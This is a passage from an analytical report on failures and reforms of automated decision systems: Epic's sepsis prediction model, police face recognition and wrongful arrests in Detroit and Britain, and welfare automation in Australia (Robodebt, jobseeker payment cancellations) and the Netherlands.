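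The 60% figure also overstates how many patients the model can help. Version 2 can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of cases there and at most 54% at any of the four systems.

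### Whether Epic fixed the original fault

Comparing Michigan's 2021 AUROC of 0.63 with the 0.82 to 0.92 reported in 2026 would exaggerate the improvement, because the newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern US, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for version 2 across 198,494 visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure would probably have been much lower if they had studied only admitted patients.

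The model's measured performance also depended on the definition of sepsis. On the same visits, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms for Sepsis-3, 7%, 11% and 6% of alerts were correct, respectively. The share was lower under the quality-reporting definition than under Sepsis-3 because the quality-reporting definition counted fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis. A vendor could therefore report a higher AUROC by changing the definition without changing the model.

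A better test of the original fault is to discard every score recorded after clinicians began to act, as Kamran and colleagues did with version 1. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's performance dropped little or not at all when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. Performance fell to 0.75 when they also discarded scores recorded after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first of these orders, and version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

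Version 2 therefore relies much less on what doctors already know. But researchers still can't tell how well it finds patients whom doctors miss completely. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never gets a culture and antibiotics isn't counted as having sepsis, so an alert for such a patient counts as a false alarm even if the patient had sepsis.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from local training. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals near Boston. They found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the locally trained versions. None of these studies compared versions with and without local training on the same patients.

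Some models may need less adaptation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested a model from Duke University at four emergency departments in another health system and got AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). But emergency departments are an easier setting for sepsis models, so the result doesn't show that Duke's model would generalize better than Epic's across whole hospitals.

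### Hospitals that kept the old version

Epic's customers had to decide to switch to version 2, and many did not, whereas Tesla and Waymo could send a fix to nearly every car within months. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, almost three years after its release, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

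Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, turned on version 1 in December 2022, a month after version 2 came out and 18 months after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

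A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health pooled external tests published up to August 2025 and found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of version 2, but the results still matter for patients at hospitals that run version 1.

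### What a hospital has to decide

A hospital that installs version 2 still has to choose a threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold. The right setting also depends on how many extra patients the staff can check. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged about one visit in five, and nearly nine of every ten flagged patients did not have sepsis.

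The safest way to choose an alert threshold is to run the model silently first. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months in 2024, storing the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. This allowed the hospital to count the alerts each threshold would have produced before nurses had to respond to any. A silent run also prevents alerts from influencing who gets a sepsis diagnosis.

Next, the hospital has to decide how often to repeat an alert. The model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. In their simulation, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were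 false.

Silencing alerts can also hide a correct warning. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and an eight-hour mute lowered it to 0.53. They think this happens because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which then mutes the later warning. These figures come from one health system and from the version of the model without local training. But they suggest that a hospital should test its silencing rule along with the model, because a rule meant to protect staff from too many alerts could undo much of the new model's improvement.

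Finally, someone has to respond to the alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside nurse, or a team in a short meeting, could sort true alerts from false ones, or that the hospital could put flagged patients on a watchlist. A watchlist makes better use of the model than an alarm that requires immediate action. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would need to check only four to eight alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis.

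Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance on monitoring AI tools isn't binding. After the 2021 study, Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software and for open models that hospitals can easily test and switch off. For now, finding out that a sepsis model works poorly depends largely on a hospital having the staff and interest to check.

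### Whether patients did better

None of the validation studies of version 2 measured whether it saved lives. The strongest claims about saving lives concern other models, and in each case the hospital changed both its software and how its staff worked.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates COMPOSER, a model built at UC San Diego that labels a case "indeterminate" if it is too unlike the model's training data. Two emergency departments turned on its alerts in December 2022. The researchers used 705 days of earlier data to forecast the death rate among sepsis patients over the next 145 days without the alerts. The observed rate was 9.5%, compared with a forecast of 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than forecast.

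Much of this benefit depends on the forecast. Before the alerts, 10.3% of sepsis patients died, so deaths actually fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the benefit is a rise that the researchers expected but that didn't happen. They adjusted for the season and for how ill patients were, so the forecast may well be right. But the drop was significant at only one of the two sites, and there was no comparison group because all the university's emergency departments used the model.

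San Diego had also planned carefully who would get the alerts. It sent them to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than emergency doctors do, and each nurse received fewer than two a month. In more than half of cases, the nurse replied that they would tell a doctor immediately. A hospital that used the same model but sent every alert to a busy doctor could get a different result.

Johns Hopkins researchers studied TREWS, a model that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Their analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged before they received antibiotics (HealthDay (2022)). In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The same model flagged all of these patients, so the difference can't be due to better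 predictions. Faster responses may explain it, but clinicians may also respond faster on quieter wards or when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

At one hospital, TREWS also replaced a simpler tool, a pop-up that staff received whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. A comparison of death rates before and after the change therefore could not have separated the effect of the new model from that of the new way of working. Pooled studies have a similar weakness. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis, concludes that automated sepsis alerts can reduce deaths and that machine-learning alerts seem to help more than fixed rules, but hospitals that buy a sophisticated model may also put more effort into responding to its alerts.

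### Trials that separate the alert from its surroundings

Randomised trials provide better evidence, and one appears to have used version 1 of Epic's model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 sepsis patients in one hospital's emergency department. For some of them, an early-warning flag appeared in the record and the system automatically notified a pharmacist. Their median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Boussina and colleagues describe what seems to be the same trial and identify the model as Epic's.

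This result supports Dobbe's view that an organization can get good outcomes from an unreliable model. A pharmacist who prepares the drugs early can save time even if many of the alerts are wrong. But the trial was small, and because it tested the flag and the pharmacist together, it can't show how much each contributed.

In another trial, which came closer to isolating the alert's effect, showing clinicians a prediction apparently did nothing by itself. Scott and colleagues used the staggered rollout described earlier, making warnings of septic shock visible to clinicians at different sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that 39.0% of patients met the trial's main treatment goal with the alerts and 38.9% without them. Shock and the time to antibiotics didn't change materially either.

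The same review describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of a different score, which predicts that a patient will soon get worse. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, a nurse and a doctor met to discuss the case. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but didn't get a meeting. The first group needed an escalation in care 10.4 percentage points less often. The study measured the effect of the alert and the meeting on patients near the threshold, but it didn't test whether a more accurate score would have helped more.

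To separate the effects of the model and the workflow, researchers would need to change each while holding the other constant. The four health systems in the 2026 study replaced version 1 with version 2 but left their response to alerts unchanged. They could compare deaths and time to antibiotics before and after the switch, and a new workflow would be unlikely to explain any improvement. The organizations that still use version 1 could test both the model and the workflow by upgrading their hospitals in random order, with a response team at half of them.

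## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

A face recognition search, like a sepsis alert, produces a lead that someone must check. A false sepsis alert usually takes up some of a nurse's time, but a false face match can put an innocent person in jail. The software has improved greatly, yet American police have kept arresting people on false matches. Detroit responded by limiting what its officers may do with a match. British police chiefs instead changed a setting in the software, then reversed the change a month later.

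### How a search finds a lookalike

Police usually need a **one-to-many search**, which compares a photo of an unknown person, called the probe, with every photo in a database. Unlocking a phone requires only one comparison, with the owner's face. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the steps of a search. The software finds the face in the probe, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The software then compares this template with that of each stored photo and calculates a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. The search returns a ranked list of the candidates with the highest scores.

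Two settings control the list of candidates, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that British police use. One is the maximum number of candidates, and the other is the threshold, the lowest score that puts a face on the list. Without a threshold, the search always returns somebody, so if the police have no photo of the culprit on file, everyone on the list is innocent.

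A very low error rate per comparison can produce many false candidates, because each search makes millions of comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in ten million comparisons, a search of ten million photos will return one false candidate on average.

| False matches per comparison | False candidates expected in a database of 10 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
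| 1 in 1 million | 10 | practically certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 530 million | 0.02 | 2% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but a detective's search would return ten wrong names. The last row shows roughly what the best software achieves with good photos.

### What NIST's tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies choose to submit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. In early 2025, the best system missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots. When the person wasn't in the database, it returned a false match about once in 300 searches, or one in 530 million comparisons. The miss rate had fallen by a factor of five since 2020.

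The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests and had cut its errors in a border-control test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not publish the error rates. NIST paused its tests in mid-2025 to bring in new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*), so results from before and after the pause may not be comparable.

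These figures were measured on good photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system that misses one match in 500 between two mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compares a visa photo with a picture from a kiosk. Images from a shop's security camera are usually worse than kiosk pictures, because the person may be far away, badly lit or looking down. There is no large collection of such images with known identities, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for an ordinary police search.

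Errors also differ between groups of people. Among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, the rate of false matches was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. These ratios come from one-to-one comparisons, and photos from different countries may also differ in lighting and cameras. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST found in 2019 that the most accurate one-to-many systems had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, while many less accurate ones had more false positives for women and for African and East Asian people. The difference in errors between groups therefore depends a good deal on which product a police force chooses.

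### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A face recognition search matched a grainy image of a man filmed in the store to Robert Williams's driver's licence photo, and Detroit police arrested Williams in 2020. The prosecutor later dismissed the case, according to WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*.

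After the false match, a detective still had to get a warrant before police could arrest Williams. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, alleged that the detective left facts out of his request and so misled the judge who approved it (ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*). It also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks. Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 without admitting liability and paid Williams $300,000.

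Police usually held a lineup between the face recognition search and the warrant. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to police putting the person from the search into a lineup with no other evidence against them. If a witness picks that person, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence and may see no need to look for anything that contradicts them.

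Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 despite obvious contradicting evidence. They held her for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. If the ACLU of Michigan is right about the lineups, the same faulty procedure that led to Williams's wrongful arrest led to Woodruff's three years later.

### Whether better software makes the lookalike more convincing

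Suppose police search a database of ten million people for a thief whose photo isn't in it. A weak algorithm might return someone who resembles him only vaguely, and a detective would reject the match at once. A better algorithm may find the person who looks most like him. Better software could therefore produce fewer wrong candidates while making each one harder to reject. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult cases that people can't reliably correct.

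A lineup makes this problem worse. If a witness guesses among six photos, an innocent suspect has a one-in-six chance of being picked. But the search chose this suspect because his face resembles the thief's, while the police choose the other five people to fit a description, such as a heavy man of about 40. A witness who remembers the thief well then has a good reason to pick the lookalike. That choice doesn't independently confirm the search result, because both rely on the same resemblance. This is an inference from how the two procedures work, and the size of the effect is unclear.

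More accurate software helps when the search can return no match. With good photos, pictures of the same person usually get much higher similarity scores than pictures of different people, so a high threshold can exclude lookalikes and keep most true matches. But when the photo is blurred, the scores overlap, and any threshold low enough to find the culprit will also include lookalikes.

### Detroit's 2024 settlement

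The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement and the police department's new rules. Detroit had already changed its policies after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The settlement bars the city from weakening the new protections for four years, and the court can enforce it until June 2028. The main rules are these:

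- Police may search only with still images, and only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with any match before the investigator receives it.
- A match alone does not justify a photo lineup. A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence connects the person to the crime.
- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup. The officer who runs it must not know which photo shows the suspect, and may not tell the witness about the search.
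- A match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.

The first rule is an operating restriction, and it would have barred the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list.

The second examiner is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since a good lookalike can fool two people as easily as one. Requiring independent evidence is a stronger safeguard because phone records, fingerprints and DNA don't depend on what anyone looks like. It also works whether the false match came from a bad photo, a biased algorithm or the culprit's absence from the database. But it relies on supervisors to refuse weak requests from their own detectives. The department tries to ensure this by treating any violation as major misconduct, with dismissal as the penalty.

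The examiner's report must also list any features of the probe image that make a match less reliable and any changes the examiner made to it. It must give the number and dates of the other photos of the matched person in the database. If the database holds eight photos of a man and only one resembles the thief, that is a reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors receive the report when they file charges.

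Detroit's rules bind only its own police, and many other American police departments have no comparable court-enforced limits. However, some state and local governments have passed laws that prohibit or restrict the use of face recognition, especially by police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

### Counting wrongful arrests

Known wrongful arrests are too rare to show within a few years whether the settlement worked. The ACLU of Michigan counted three in Detroit before the settlement, all of Black people. If they are spread over the six and a half years of old cases that the settlement requires to be audited, that is about one every 26 months. At that rate, Detroit would expect about one more in the first 27 months after the settlement, and would have about a 35% chance of seeing none even if the new rules did nothing.

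The audit could provide a better measure because the auditors must record whether independent evidence supported each arrest or warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. A second audit of later cases would show whether officers now gather that evidence before they arrest someone. Weekly reports to the city's Board of Police Commissioners give the number of searches and leads, which shows how often police use face recognition, but the rules don't require the reports to include the number of arrests.

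Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. In a recent case, police arrested a grandmother in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail, couldn't pay her bills and lost her home. In an earlier case, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search matched him to a grainy photo of a hooded man with a partly hidden face. Police had no corroborating evidence against him.

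Three of the nine or more cases came from Detroit, but this doesn't show that its police were unusually careless. They may have run more searches, or their victims may have found lawyers more easily.

No one knows how many wrongful arrests have gone undetected. Some suspects may never learn that a face recognition search led the police to them, and others may accept a plea deal before anyone questions the match. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition leads in their first five years of using the technology. If 1% of those were mistakes, New York would have had about 29 wrongful arrests, three times the documented national total.

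### The police case for face recognition

Police value these searches because they often have a picture of a suspect and no name. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, describes face recognition as a key tool for identifying suspects quickly and notes that it can also help identify missing or dead people. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photos of people in custody. Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

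These are real benefits, though arrest totals can't show how many suspects the police would have found anyway. Restricting searches also means that some culprits will go free. Under its rules, Detroit accepts that outcome for lesser crimes. British police chiefs faced the same trade-off when they set the threshold.

### Britain's higher threshold

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) that their facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were losing leads, as Wilding and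 Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

NPL's published test shows what a threshold can do. It searched a database of about 180,000 photos for people who weren't in it, so every match was false. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches in 3,914 searches. At 0.8 there were many more for some groups than for others:

| Person in the probe photo | Searches with a false match at 0.8 |
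|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The higher threshold also made the software miss more correct matches. In searches for people who were in the database, it ranked the right person first 99.9% of the time with no threshold, but only 91.9% of the time with a threshold of 0.9.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If false matches rise in proportion, the rate for white people would go from 0.04% to about 4%, and most searches for a Black person who isn't in the database would return at least one wrong candidate. The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say which threshold they use. But the Home Office says the police setting finds over 99% of people who are in the database, which suggests the threshold is below 0.9.

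The fall from 56% to 14% is weak evidence that the higher threshold made the tool less useful. At 25,000 searches a month, it means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, but that figure includes wrong matches as well as correct ones. In NPL's test, a threshold of 0.9 removed only 8% of correct top matches. It would probably remove many more on blurred street footage, so the forces' complaint may have been partly justified. The forces could have checked this by counting how many of the lost matches would have led to a confirmed identification.

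Changing the threshold is a model fix by the test used earlier, because it changes what the software does without requiring officers to behave differently. It needed no retraining and took effect at once. But it lasted only as long as the organization supported it, and the people who wanted more leads had more influence than those whom a false match might harm. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

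The Home Office relies on officers to catch false matches. A trained operator and then an investigator must review each match and seek other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. That is a better record than the American one, but it relies on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and nobody knows how many innocent people they have questioned after false matches.

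A newer model could make the choice easier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database was still running version 5.5 of its software, although version 5.9 was available, and that the vendor says later versions greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia, and planned to try it with police in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in NPL's tests, the Idemia algorithm found every person who was in the database and made no false matches for any group. It did so only within a certain range of thresholds, so the result will hold in practice only if forces stay within that range even when a search returns no leads.

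## Reforms after Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the police cases, software identified the wrong person and officers believed the result. Australia's Robodebt scheme did its arithmetic correctly but billed people for money they didn't owe, because the government had chosen the wrong calculation. In the Netherlands, a biased model helped choose which parents to check for benefit fraud, and harsh rules then drove many of them into debt. Both governments responded mainly with organizational measures, but other automated checks on people who depend on public money later turned out to be unlawful or discriminatory in both countries.

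### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually cover a whole year. Robodebt used income averaging, which meant dividing the annual figure by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

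Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,600 in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16. She claims benefits only when she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real income test), the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$6,800 in all, even though she owes nothing.

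Averaging can also understate a real debt. If the same woman had claimed A$560 in a fortnight when she earned A$2,600, she would owe the full A$560, but the system would calculate a debt of only A$425. The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who move in and out of casual work rarely do.

The government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, in August 2022. The preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes averaging without other evidence as a "patently unreliable methodology". The method was also unlawful because benefit law did not let officials calculate a debt that way.

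### What a software change could have done

A programmer who compared Robodebt's calculations with its specification would have found no bug. A test against real payslips would have revealed the problem, but better software couldn't have solved it with the same data. Somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight has the same annual total as the casual worker, though possibly only one of them owes money. A machine-learning model could estimate which pattern was more likely, but its estimate would not be evidence that a particular person earned money in a particular fortnight.

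A change to the software's rules could have prevented most of the false debts. The software could have used averaged income only to find mismatches, and blocked any bill until staff had payslips or bank statements for the relevant fortnights. But this would have brought back much of the human work that the scheme had removed, and senior officials would first have had to accept that the law required the change.

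Several officials, including the chief lawyer of the Department of Social Services, knew Robodebt was illegal, but the department left its legal advice in draft, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept using it against everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court ruled against it in late 2019, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

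The commission still considered automation "a key factor in the harm it did". An official applying the same unlawful formula by hand would have sent far fewer bills and might have noticed that the recipients had not been working.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Officials used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If a parent had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove that she had paid her own share, the administration often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Appeals seldom helped, because the highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

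Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

A made-up example shows how the model and the rules did different kinds of harm. Two groups of parents are the same size, one with foreign nationality and one with Dutch. In each group, one parent in ten has made a €500 mistake on a €10,000 allowance. The model selects 300 foreign parents and 100 Dutch parents for checks, so officials find 30 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second.

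| Checks | Amount reclaimed per mistake | Foreign parents pay | Dutch parents pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (300 and 100) | €10,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Equal (200 and 200) | €10,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Biased (300 and 100) | €500 | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| Equal (200 and 200) | €500 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Correcting only the model would spread the losses evenly between foreign and Dutch parents, but 40 families would still lose €10,000 each. If only the rule were corrected, total losses would fall by 95%, though foreign parents would still pay three times as much as Dutch parents. The example leaves out parents who had made no mistake, who needed an effective way to appeal that neither change would have given them.

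### What the two governments changed

The Australian commission made 57 recommendations in July 2023. That November, the government accepted 56 of them, at least in principle, and refused to end the confidentiality of cabinet documents. It accepted a recommendation to reform the law on automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department has since consulted on rules for the whole government. In September 2025, the government also agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle a second legal claim.

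The Netherlands focused on making algorithms visible. It opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, and the interior ministry had already commissioned a questionnaire that helps agencies assess an algorithm's effect on human rights. Since 2023 the data protection authority has coordinated how the country's regulators supervise algorithms. It had fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using applicants' nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Such fines are a weak deterrent because one part of the state pays another and no official loses any money.

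These measures give someone a reason to look at a system, but none of them corrects a model or a rule by itself. They prevent harm only if that person finds the fault and can stop it. Public bodies will have further duties when the EU's rules for users of high-risk AI systems take effect.

### Unlawful cancellations under Australia's jobseeker rules

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system, has penalised jobseekers since 2018 for failures such as missing an appointment. People who collect demerit points can enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third ends their payments. They then have to wait four weeks and apply again.

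In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the rule for these penalties, so officials no longer have to impose one whenever a person has no reasonable excuse. They now have to consider whether cancelling a payment is appropriate in the circumstances, for instance when somebody misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Nobody made that second decision, according to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies. As soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, the software cancelled the payment, as it had before the law changed. This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

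The fault arose because teams relied on each other's understanding. At the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR believed that the amendment only confirmed existing practice. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting about its questions was "critically important". After DEWR assured it that nothing would change, Services Australia raised no further concerns.

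Both agencies had quality checks, but none caught the error. DEWR's tests compared the software with the department's own business rules, which no longer matched the law. Counting how often officials made exceptions would have been more useful. They cancelled payments 985 times (twice for some people) without making a single exception. If they had considered each case, and only one in 100 deserved leniency, the chance of this happening would have been about one in 20,000.

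Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, after the Robodebt commission had reported, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but kept cancelling payments until July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had left jobseekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

The response to Robodebt delayed one of the safeguards. The 2022 law required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. DEWR had a draft, but after the commission reported, the secretary postponed the framework so that it would be consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and amended it later. DEWR consulted the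 public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework, and was still considering the feedback in late October.

People who had lost their payments then had trouble getting full compensation. By December 2025, 604 of them had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,450 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) called the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the department had caused. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of those using the employment service. The software cancelled everyone's payment in the same way, so this difference must have come from the earlier decisions and circumstances that brought people into the penalty zone.

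The 964 cases may be a small part of the problem. The same report mentions concerns about the agencies' separate power to cancel payments when people did not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. It cites a *Guardian* article on a new analysis, which found that more than 300,000 Australians had had payments cancelled illegally. In a June 2025 review, the consultancy Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that its logic did not match the law.

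In December 2025 the government announced that people would make the decisions to reduce or cancel payments, and that it would remove automation where the law requires it (DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025)). The Point (2026), an outlet of the Australia Institute think tank, puts the funding at A$44 million. Cancellations for failing to reconnect resumed on 26 October 2026, although welfare groups objected that the legal concerns were unresolved and the safeguards inadequate. The power used for the 964 cancellations remains paused and is due to return in early 2027. In October, DEWR also began inviting people to claim compensation.

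### Whether the cancellations repeat Robodebt

In both cases an automated process unlawfully took money from people who had very little, so the hazard recurred even though the technical cause was different. Robodebt used invented income figures, while the later system skipped a decision that the law required.

There is also a good case for calling it a repeat by the organization. Services Australia is the renamed department that ran Robodebt. Both times, officials let software depart from the law, advocates had warned about the automation, and unfinished legal advice stayed on file while the penalties continued. However, a different department, DEWR, drafted the amendment and was responsible for the policy.

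The jobseeker cancellations were a smaller failure than Robodebt, at least if the figure of 964 is close to complete, and they ended sooner. Robodebt lasted more than four years and stopped after a court ruling. DEWR stopped the cancellations itself after 27 months and later reported them to the Ombudsman. But the discovery was partly luck, because the lawyers who found the problem were working on another question.

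### Student grants and missing records in the Netherlands

The closest Dutch parallel is a check on student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and the agency that pays the grants, DUO, used a risk profile to decide whose address to inspect. The profile was based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. It did not include nationality or ethnic origin, but it still led inspectors disproportionately to students with a migration background. The government apologised for this indirect discrimination in March 2024, and that November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

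Removing nationality from a model, the obvious lesson of the childcare scandal, would therefore not have prevented the discrimination at DUO. To detect it, DUO would have had to compare how often its profile selected students from different backgrounds, which requires data that an agency trying to avoid discrimination may be reluctant to collect.

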